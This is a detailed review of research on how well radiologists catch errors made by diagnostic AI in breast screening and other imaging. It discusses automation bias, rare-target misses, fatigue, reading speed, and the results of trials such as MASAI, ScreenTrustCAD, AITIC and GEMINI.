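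Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the case, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with the disease. If the AI was reacting to the same shadow, its flag adds no information and the probability should stay at 31%. If it detected a separate sign, the odds should rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. A radiologist who always treats the AI as separate evidence but gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5) arrives at 8 to 9, or 47%, both times, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

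The same habit can lead a radiologist to follow a redundant flag and to dismiss an informative one. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could not by itself make its advice harmful, because radiologists would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. Warning radiologists to trust AI less would not correct the double counting, because they also need to know what the AI based its output on.

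These findings are compatible with the Nottingham results, because a radiologist who moves halfway towards every AI answer can give the AI too little weight on average and still give it too much when it is wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people give AI recommendations too little weight.

Martin found that radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate or if their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A typical gap between radiologists on either trait changed the gain by less than 1 percentage point, so these traits would not help a hospital much in choosing its reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

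### Advice and drafts from language models

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on simulated breast cases in which some of the model's estimates were wrong. The wrong estimates significantly reduced how often residents chose the right next step for the patient. Residents also gave fewer correct BI-RADS grades, but that drop could be due to chance. Even when residents had graded the case correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. They gave a wrong grade but chose the right management in 4.3% of evaluations.

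A hospital that checked only the grades would have concluded that wrong advice did little harm. The residents seem to have relied on their own judgment to read the image but deferred to the model about what to do next. The residents were still in training, so specialists might not do the same.

Clinicians also review AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on such drafts. When hospitals tried the drafts in practice, clinicians used few of them and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

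Editing nearly every draft is weak evidence that clinicians catch errors. Researchers often measure how much of the text a clinician changed, so a doctor who shortens a greeting but leaves a wrong dose in place would still count as having edited the draft. To measure how many errors clinicians catch, researchers would have to insert known errors and count how many remain in the final message. Omissions would probably be the hardest errors to notice, as in drafted radiology reports.

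*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language may worsen automation bias by conveying more confidence than the output deserves. The studies it covers did not test this directly. A reader can inspect the tissue that a mark on a mammogram points to, but may have nothing to check a confident sentence against.

### Differences from routine reading

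The catch rates from these experiments may not apply to ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer. Two-thirds of the women in the Nottingham study had cancer. The AI was also wrong in 28 of 60 cases. The researchers had to include that many errors because a realistic set with 14 missed cancers would have required thousands of examinations. Readers may have noticed these frequent errors and trusted the AI less than they would a tool that is nearly always right, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

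The 14 missed cancers may also have been unusually easy for people, since a typical reader found ten of them without AI. The fall of 32 percentage points is therefore more informative than the 39%, because it compares the same readers on the same cancers. But with only 14 cancers and ten readers, the true fall could be much smaller or larger.

Warren and colleagues avoided unrealistic prevalence by starting with a representative group of women. About 93% of their arbitrations concerned healthy women, so the panels had to find a few cancers among many ordinary disagreements. However, the panels' decisions did not affect any patient, and a reader who faces no complaint or lawsuit may be quicker to dismiss an AI flag. The researchers also had panels repeat the arbitrations for ordinary double reading, instead of using the original decisions, so any such effect should have been similar in both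 arrangements. The panels read in batches of ten outside working hours, so they did not face the time pressure of a clinic with a growing queue.

De Vries and colleagues found that senior readers at Aberdeen also dismissed most of the AI's additional flags when it was used with real patients. Of 1,345 women whom the AI flagged after human readers had cleared them, the senior readers recalled 55, and 11 of those had cancer. They made about 90% of these decisions at least as fast as a routine reading. The readers were willing to overrule the AI, but only later follow-up can show how many cancers they dismissed.

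Another weakness is that most readers had little practice with the tools. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, and the rest learned from a ten-minute video, 100 example cases with answers and a short pilot. The Nottingham readers also had limited exposure to AI. Practice could make readers better at spotting a tool's errors, or more likely to accept its results without much thought.

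In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied records from one hospital system, where nearly 400 radiologists used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned to recognise correct flags, or they may have started checking flags less carefully. The two explanations can't be separated using the rejection rate, because it counts a corrected false alarm and a dismissed clot in the same way.

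## Experiments on fatigue, speed and rare findings

A screening reader may look at hundreds of mammograms in a day, nearly all of them normal. Psychologists and radiologists have studied whether people miss more when cancer is rare, when they read faster and when they work for longer. Most of these studies did not involve AI, but they help show how well a busy reader could check an AI's output.

### Rare targets

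People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, summarises laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

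Wolfe's explanation for the effect is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Eye-tracking supports the first part, since people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. Some of the misses occurred because participants had got used to pressing the "absent" key and pressed it by mistake, but most of the effect remained when they could correct such mistakes.

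*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested how the rarity of cancer affects its detection by radiologists at a US hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the routine screening list under invented names. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising it as a test. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

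The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in routine screening and an average of 12% in the test session. Of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in routine screening, seven were found by all six readers in the test session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The radiologists also recalled a smaller share of healthy women in routine screening (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. The 30% is imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers (95% confidence interval about 19% to 44%).

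A greater reluctance to recall women would produce this pattern, but it seems too small to explain all of it. Signal detection theory separates a reader's willingness to recall from the ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones, which it measures as:

*d*′ = *z*(sensitivity) + *z*(specificity)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the test session, a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 73% give a *d*′ of about 1.8. If the radiologists had kept the same *d*′ in routine screening, where their specificity was 80%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers instead of 30%. The difference between 17% and 30% may come from shorter searches or from another difference between the clinic and the laboratory, such as interruptions. This division is rough because the specificity figures are also imprecise.

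Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change prevalence alone. Radiologists would have noticed if half the women in their clinic suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory session with realistic prevalence would have needed thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since readers should try harder for patients they believe to be real. But readers who know that someone will score them may also try harder. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' overall ability to tell diseased from healthy cases, although it seemed to shift their confidence.

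### Wrong prompts about rare cancers

Experiments on rare cancers need so many images that psychologists often train students to search them. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, 2017) found the prevalence effect in people without medical training who searched mammograms for cancers. They then added prompts like those from older detection software. Correct prompts helped people find cancers, but misses rose sharply when a prompt marked the wrong place or the software left a cancer unmarked. The researchers call this over-reliance, and it resembles the automation bias seen in radiologists.

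Wrong prompts appear to do more harm when targets are rare. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues that Kunar describes, people looked for a letter T among many Ls, and an incorrect prompt hurt their performance more when Ts were rare than when they were common. This is the most direct evidence of the effect, but the task is far simpler than reading a mammogram.

Kunar's own two experiments tested when to show the prompts. In each, 20 students looked at 1,000 mammograms per condition. She had pasted a cancer from one of four real cases into 100 of each 1,000. The software marked 60 of these cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and gave no prompt for the other 20. Students missed cancers most often when there was no prompt.

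In the first experiment, students either saw the prompts immediately or could ask for them after giving an initial answer. When the prompts were optional, students asked for them in only 34% of cases and missed more cancers (32% against 26%), but they raised far fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). In the second experiment, students always saw the prompts after their initial answer. They missed fewer cancers than with immediate prompts, especially when the prompt was wrong, and false alarms did not increase.

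The second result supports reading first and consulting the AI afterwards, although this order made little difference to the six radiologists in Pesapane's experiment. A first reading done this way may be less thorough than a reading with no AI at all. In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, cited by Kunar, people examined less of an image on the first look if they knew that prompts would follow. They seem to have relied on the software to catch what they missed.

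People's reliance on software's advice can change with the form of the advice or with warnings about it. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) replaced marks on the image with a message beside it, and found that changes to the message affected how many cancers people detected. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), telling participants about the software's drawbacks made no difference, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance, even when cancers were rarer. The EU rule that overseers should remain aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little if hospitals only mention the bias in a training course.

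The direction of the results in these experiments is more informative than their size. The error rates would be alarming in a clinic, where readers recall about one woman in 20, but students have little training and nothing at stake. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that more motivated people show a smaller prevalence effect.

### Reading faster

The best-known experiment on reading speed is a pilot study of CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Five radiologists each reported 12 scans at their normal pace and 12 others, of similar difficulty, at twice that pace. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster pace.

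This experiment doubled the reading pace, so it can't show the effect of a much smaller change. The workforce figures given earlier suggested that British consultants' average time per scan may have fallen by up to 9% in five years. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, in Radiology Business, reports a broader criticism by Muroff and Berlin, who object to drawing conclusions about all radiologists from a few people reading a few scans.

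Records of ordinary reporting seem to contradict the pilot study. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, a researcher named Lazic compared scans whose reports contained a discrepancy with scans whose reports did not. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on the others. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. The comparison covered only 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays. A more basic weakness is that difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors, which could hide any harm from hurrying. An experiment avoids this problem by giving people cases of similar difficulty at different speeds.

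Only one of these experiments combined time pressure with AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

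| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignores it, 1 = adopts its estimate) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

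Time pressure made the pathologists follow the AI more closely, but it did not make them abandon a correct judgement more often. When they did abandon one, they ended up further from the truth under time pressure than without it, though this comparison uses only 19 cases on each side, too few to rule out chance.

The AI reduced the average error in both conditions, but it did not help people decide whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the total, enough for a common genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues used this decision to define a correct judgement. AI advice led people to correct a wrong judgement 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. The researchers divided the 38 cases by all 560 assessments with AI, including those in which its advice was correct, so the resulting automation bias rate of 7% is lower than the risk when the AI errs.

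Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown differs from the pressure of a long list. A pathologist with 60 slides left can still spend an extra minute on a worrying one and make up the time on the others.

### Long sessions in English breast screening

During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Psychologists have since reproduced this fall in detection over time, called the vigilance decrement, in many laboratory experiments. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, looked for it in data from six laboratory studies of radiology, each with 8 to 22 participants. AuntMinnie reports that sensitivity fell during the session in two of five datasets, and that the effect was largest when participants read 100 chest CT scans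 with limited time for each. Readers of short sets of mammograms did not get worse.

A much larger test followed in the English breast screening programme, where two people read mammograms in batches of about 35. If both start with the same woman and tire as they go, both will be least attentive to the last women in the batch. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tried to prevent this by having the second reader read the batch in the opposite order. They randomised batches from 46 centres, covering 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

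Reversing the order made no clear difference to cancer detection. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which makes the gain the researchers had hoped for, one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 points), unlikely. About 13% of women in the reversed group did not have their images read as planned, which could have hidden a slightly larger benefit. The second reader could see the first reader's decision in most centres, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that hid it.

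The order didn't matter because a single reader found as many cancers at the 40th position in a batch as at the first. Between those positions, the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers were dismissing more false alarms without missing more cancers.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short to tire anyone. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore reanalysed the trial's data in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counting how many women each reader had assessed since their last pause of at least 20 minutes. They also added cancers that appeared within three years of a negative screen.

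| Position since the last break | Recall rate | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.7% | 74 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.7% | 61 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.2% | 55 seconds |

Readers became a quarter faster and recalled fewer healthy women, with no significant fall in the share of cancers detected. The researchers recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

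Their figures are still consistent with a small fall in detection. They estimate that the odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women this compounds to 0.96, a fall of about 4%, with a range from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, which the researchers contrast with their own, found a 5% fall in cancers detected over the first 100 cases. The two estimates are almost the same, but only the Norwegian one was statistically significant.

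By the 100th case, the Norwegian readers were also recalling about 10 fewer healthy women per 1,000 women screened and detecting 0.2 fewer cancers, or about 50 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed. Faster reading accounted for an estimated 17% of the drop in cancer detection. The results from both countries are consistent with readers gradually becoming less willing to recall women. This change leads to few additional missed cancers if readers start out by recalling women with very slight signs, most of whom are healthy.

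These results don't show that tired readers perform well, because the English readers chose their own pace and breaks and could stop if they felt their concentration slipping. The researchers found the same trends in recall and speed in sessions of every length, but that doesn't show how someone would have performed if made to continue. A mammogram also stays on the screen until the reader decides, whereas a radar signal soon disappears. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, performance hardly declined over time at a low or moderate workload but did decline when images came quickly. A hospital that set a fast pace and fixed the breaks would be closer to the condition with fast images.

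### Long shifts and busy days

Studies of hospital shifts give more reason for concern than the breast screening data. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten residents working shifts of more than ten hours, which compared preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images. Major discrepancies, which might have affected the patient, occurred in 2% of the reports from the last two hours and in 1% of earlier ones. A second study, of 2.9 million examinations, linked longer shifts and higher volumes to more major discrepancies.

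These shifts are much longer than a screening session and often include nights and emergencies. Patients who arrive late in a shift may also be sicker and have more findings that could be missed. The records therefore show an association in routine work but don't establish that fatigue causes it.

Radiologists have more chances to make an error on shifts with more examinations, even if the risk per examination never changes. This weakens some of the evidence that high volume makes them less accurate. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that neuroradiologists interpreted an average of 46.6 examinations on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. A constant risk could produce a similar gap. If half of all shifts had 20 examinations and half had 60, with the same small risk of error for each examination, shifts with an error would average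 about 50 examinations and the others about 40. To show that radiologists are less accurate on busy shifts, researchers would need to compare errors per examination.

### Why AI misses may be harder to notice than cancers

Cancer is rare in screening, and cancers that an AI system misses are rarer still. At the prevalence of 6 in 1,000 assumed earlier, a reader who assesses 5,000 women a year will see about 30 with cancer. Software with a sensitivity of 80% would miss six of these cancers, and software with 95% would miss one or two, so the reader could work for months without encountering an AI miss.

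If the AI result is visible, it also divides the list into two groups with very different cancer rates. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 1% of the whole list had cancer, compared with 15% of the women the AI flagged and about 0.1% of the others. Readers who learn this from experience may search the unflagged images less carefully, because cancer is about nine times rarer there than in the whole list. The division was less extreme for Kunar's students. Cancer was present in 26% of the images with a prompt and 3% of those without, and the students missed the most cancers when there was no prompt.

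The idea that AI misses are harder to notice because they are so rare is an inference from separate findings, and none of these experiments tested it at the prevalence of real screening. The prevalence effect may also level off, so that lowering prevalence from 1% to 0.1% adds few misses. The English evidence on long sessions does not settle the matter, because cancer was equally rare at the start and end of a session. A reader who missed cancers because of their rarity would have missed them at a steady rate throughout. For the same reason, extra breaks would probably not reduce these misses.

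In the closest test, physicians had to notice when an AI system was malfunctioning. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* concludes that malfunctions may be difficult for physicians to detect. Making them reach their own judgement first did not improve their oversight. A malfunction that affects many patients ought to be easier to spot than an isolated miss by software that is working normally.

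AI false alarms outnumber cancers, so readers see them constantly. The same reluctance to recall that makes people miss rare cancers should help them dismiss false alarms, and readers in England and Norway did recall fewer healthy women as their sessions went on. A heavy, mostly normal workload could therefore lead readers to catch a larger share of the AI's false alarms but a smaller share of the cancers it misses. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment of Evans and colleagues with cancers that an AI system had missed, placed in a routine worklist alongside the system's ordinary results.

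## Trials of AI in breast screening

Trials in screening programmes avoid the main weakness of reader studies, because cancer is as rare as in routine screening and readers' decisions affect real women. But most of these trials count the cancers that readers and AI find together. This is the right measure for deciding whether a programme can safely use AI, but it gives much less information about how well readers correct the AI's errors.

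### The MASAI trial

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden ran MASAI, which they believe is the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. A computer assigned each woman after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither she nor the radiographer knew her group. The radiologists did know, and sixteen of them read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

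One radiologist read each examination that the AI gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring examinations. The designers had aimed to put about a tenth of examinations at each level, but only 7.2% scored 10 and needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers.

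| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. They recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The researchers did not time the radiologists, so they did not measure the hours saved. Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, one radiologist would have saved 4.6 months of work over the first 80,000 women. The saving would be smaller if radiologists read more slowly when they know nobody else will look at the images.

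### What non-inferiority means for the interval cancers

MASAI's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers. That is accurate for the women in the trial, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, with a margin of 20% more interval cancers. It would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates (with AI to without) lay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In a group of this size, 18% more would mean about 17 additional women with an interval cancer.

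Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against workload. The margin is therefore partly a judgement about how many extra interval cancers to accept in exchange for saving so many readings. A programme with plenty of readers might reasonably require a smaller margin.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031) but needs careful interpretation. The researchers divided the cancers found at screening by the sum of those and the interval cancers, giving 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 extra cancers in the AI group probably had counterparts in the other group that caused no symptoms within two years. Radiologists would find some of those at the next screen, but others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary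 treatment.

Sensitivity can be misleading for cancers in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The radiologists found 68 of these cancers with AI and 45 without, yet their sensitivity was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Few in situ cancers cause symptoms between screens, so the calculation leaves out most of those that radiologists miss.

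The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring about unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to become dangerous. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), though the researchers present this comparison as descriptive only. A fall in advanced cancers at later screening rounds would be better evidence that the women benefit.

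### Cancers found by single readers

Lång and colleagues' interim analysis of the first 80,000 women breaks down the AI group's results by risk score. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| AI risk score | Examinations | Radiologists reading each | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
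| 10 (high) | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Single readers found 36 cancers, only six of them in the low-risk group. At 50 examinations an hour, they spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer they found in the low-risk group and 4 hours for each one in the intermediate-risk group.

If only a score of 10 counts as an AI flag, the AI missed all 36 cancers and the readers corrected those misses. But the software could also mark suspicious areas on examinations with a score of 8 or 9, so it may have helped the readers find some of the 30 cancers in that group. The readers also may not have found all 36 cancers from the images, because some women told staff about symptoms such as a lump. Symptoms were the reason for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9.

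The researchers deliberately let readers see the risk scores. They expected readers to recall fewer healthy women after seeing a low score and to overlook fewer cancers after seeing a high one. They call this a beneficial bias. The bias also makes readers less inclined to recall women whose cancers the AI has missed. The researchers accepted this drawback because there are so few such women.

In the full trial, readers recalled only 38.9% of the women with roughly the highest 1% of scores, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists need to make the final decision. The specificity suggests that the readers were usually right to reject a flag, but data on later cancers among the women they did not recall would be needed to show how often they were wrong.

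### Testing the system and testing the reviewer

A trial can show that readers with AI do as well as two readers without it, yet leave the catch rate (the share of the AI's misses that readers find) unknown. Suppose that two programmes each screen 100 women with cancer. In the first, the AI flags 90 of them, and the reader recalls those 90 but none of the other ten. In the second, the AI flags 80, and the reader recalls those 80 and ten of the other 20. Both programmes find 90 cancers, so a trial would measure the same sensitivity for both, even though the catch rate is 0% in the first and 50% in the second.

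The difference would matter if an update or a new X-ray machine lowered the AI's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell by ten points, the first programme would find ten fewer cancers, while the second would find only five fewer if its catch rate stayed the same.

To measure how often readers catch cancers that the AI misses, researchers need the AI's result and the reader's decision for every woman, and every cancer found up to and including the next screening round. They can then take the women with cancer whom the AI did not flag and count how many the reader recalled. They also need each cancer's location to check the AI's marks.

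Even these data would not show whether the AI's low score had made the reader less careful. Kristina Lång told AuntMinnieEurope that her team is now running the same software on the control group's examinations. This should let them compare one reader who saw a low score with two who did not. A more direct test would be to hide the score on a random sample of low-scoring examinations and see whether readers found more cancers in them.

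*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* illustrates such data. The researchers ran an AI system with a similar ten-level score on 13,896 past examinations that radiologists had read without AI, including 1,254 from women with cancer. The AI gave 135 of the cancers a score of 1 to 7. Two readers had found 26 of these at screening, a catch rate of 19%, and the other 109 appeared later as interval cancers.

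That figure understates the readers' performance, because many interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs at the previous screen. If this were true of the 109, the readers would have caught roughly half of the cancers that were visible enough to catch. The true share is uncertain, since cancers with low AI scores are probably harder to see than average.

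The Norwegian data also suggest that a programme would miss more cancers if it removed the second reader. The readers found 69 cancers that the AI had scored below 10, and for 21 of these only one of the two readers had raised a concern. A single reader would have missed about half of the 21 on average, or 15% of the 69. MASAI removed the second reader for this same range of scores.

### ScreenTrustCAD

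The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm tested whether AI could replace one of two readers. Two radiologists still read every examination, without seeing the AI result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case at a consensus meeting, where they could see the AI's findings. The researchers could then work out how one radiologist and the AI would have performed together. According to de Vries and colleagues, this pair found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

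*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) later examined how the consensus meetings treated each kind of flag among 54,991 women.

| Who flagged the woman | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
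| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| AI and both radiologists | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Radiologists at the meetings recalled women three times as often after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI alone. Yet the recalled women were more than six times as likely to have cancer if the flag had come from the AI. This suggests that the radiologists required stronger evidence to act on an AI flag than on a colleague's, as the panels in Warren and colleagues' study may also have done.

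The percentages don't prove that the radiologists used a double standard. The AI may have flagged a few fairly obvious cancers and many harmless scars. Radiologists who applied the same standard to everyone would then recall few of these women, and a large share of those recalled would have cancer. The important figure is the number of cancers among the 1,800 women who were flagged only by the AI and not recalled after the meetings. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers planned to analyse interval cancers once enough time had passed.

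Because the radiologists read without seeing the AI result, ScreenTrustCAD also shows what independent human readers add. They found 18 of the 235 cancers in the table that the AI had not flagged. To do so, they sent 2,487 women to a consensus meeting and recalled 605 who did not have cancer, or about 34 for each cancer found. Among women flagged only by the AI, the meetings found 19 cancers and recalled 67 healthy women, or between three and four for each cancer. Even with good readers, catching the cancers that the AI missed therefore meant recalling roughly ten times as many healthy women per cancer.

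ScreenTrustCAD is better than MASAI for studying the reviewers but worse for predicting what would happen if a programme removed a reader, because each radiologist in Stockholm knew that a colleague would read the same images. A radiologist paired only with software might read more carefully or might come to rely on it.

### AITIC and examinations that nobody reads

In MASAI, a radiologist had to read about 5,000 low-risk examinations to find one cancer. Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested whether anyone needs to read such examinations in the AITIC trial of 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, software classified low-risk examinations as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

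Every examination in the trial also had standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical. The low-risk examinations that went unread under the AI strategy still had this double reading.

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the *Nature Medicine* abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reproduces. The recall rate rose by 14.8% and did not meet the trial's standard for non-inferiority. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the rise as 4.8% to 5.5% but wrongly describes it as non-inferior. Over the whole trial, these differences amount to roughly 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers detected.

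*Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the Córdoba programme has no consensus meeting or arbitration, so a woman returns for tests if either reader wants to recall her. In Sweden, a meeting could dismiss doubtful cases. This difference may explain why recalls rose in Córdoba. The increase occurred only with ordinary mammograms. Recall and detection both remained stable with tomosynthesis, which produces X-ray images of the breast in thin slices.

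The AI strategy could have missed cancers that standard reading found and still had the higher detection rate, if AI support helped readers find a larger number of others. Every examination went through both strategies, so the researchers can count the missed cancers directly. MASAI's results suggest that there would be few. Its single readers found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 low-risk examinations. At that rate, readers would find about four cancers in the roughly 20,000 examinations that the AI strategy left unread. Two readers might have found a few more, and the two countries' patients and imaging methods differ.

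A programme that adopted the AI strategy would have no standard readers to reveal such losses. It would have to wait for interval cancers and the next screening round, or pay radiologists to read a sample of the low-risk examinations.

### GEMINI in Aberdeen

The GEMINI evaluation by de Vries and colleagues also kept both human readers, whose routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. The extra review described earlier, of women flagged only by the AI, found 11 more, an increase of 10.4%. Four of these 11 women had already been through arbitration, so the AI's flags prompted senior readers to reconsider decisions their service had just made.

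When the senior readers dismissed a flag, the most common reason was that the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram (54%), followed by benign features (30%). They recalled 0.8% of the women whose images they reviewed for 30 seconds or less, compared with 5 of the 16 whose images took two to five minutes. Worrying images naturally take longer to review, so this doesn't show that the quick reviews were careless. The researchers plan to monitor interval cancers, which would show whether the quick dismissals were safe.

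In the "triage negatives" simulation mentioned earlier, the AI replaces the second reader only if it and the first reader both clear the woman. At one AI threshold, this cut human readings by 37% without losing any of the 106 cancers, because the second reader had found none that the first reader and the AI had both cleared. This is good evidence for the design, though zero losses out of 106 is still consistent with a true loss of up to about 3%.

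The first readers in this simulation had worked as usual, with a second reader after them. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed in their simulations that readers perform equally well when the workload changes. That assumption may well be wrong for a service that adopts AI because it is short of readers.

The saving also depends on how many arbitrators settle each doubtful case. The main design, which combined this replacement with the extra review of AI flags, would cut human readings by 31% with one arbitrator per case but by only 19% with three.

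GEMINI also shows why a service needs spare readers. The AI could not process about 10% of the examinations it received, and an IT error kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. Nobody's care suffered, because two people were still reading every examination. Without second readers, the service would have had to find people for about 5,000 additional readings at short notice.

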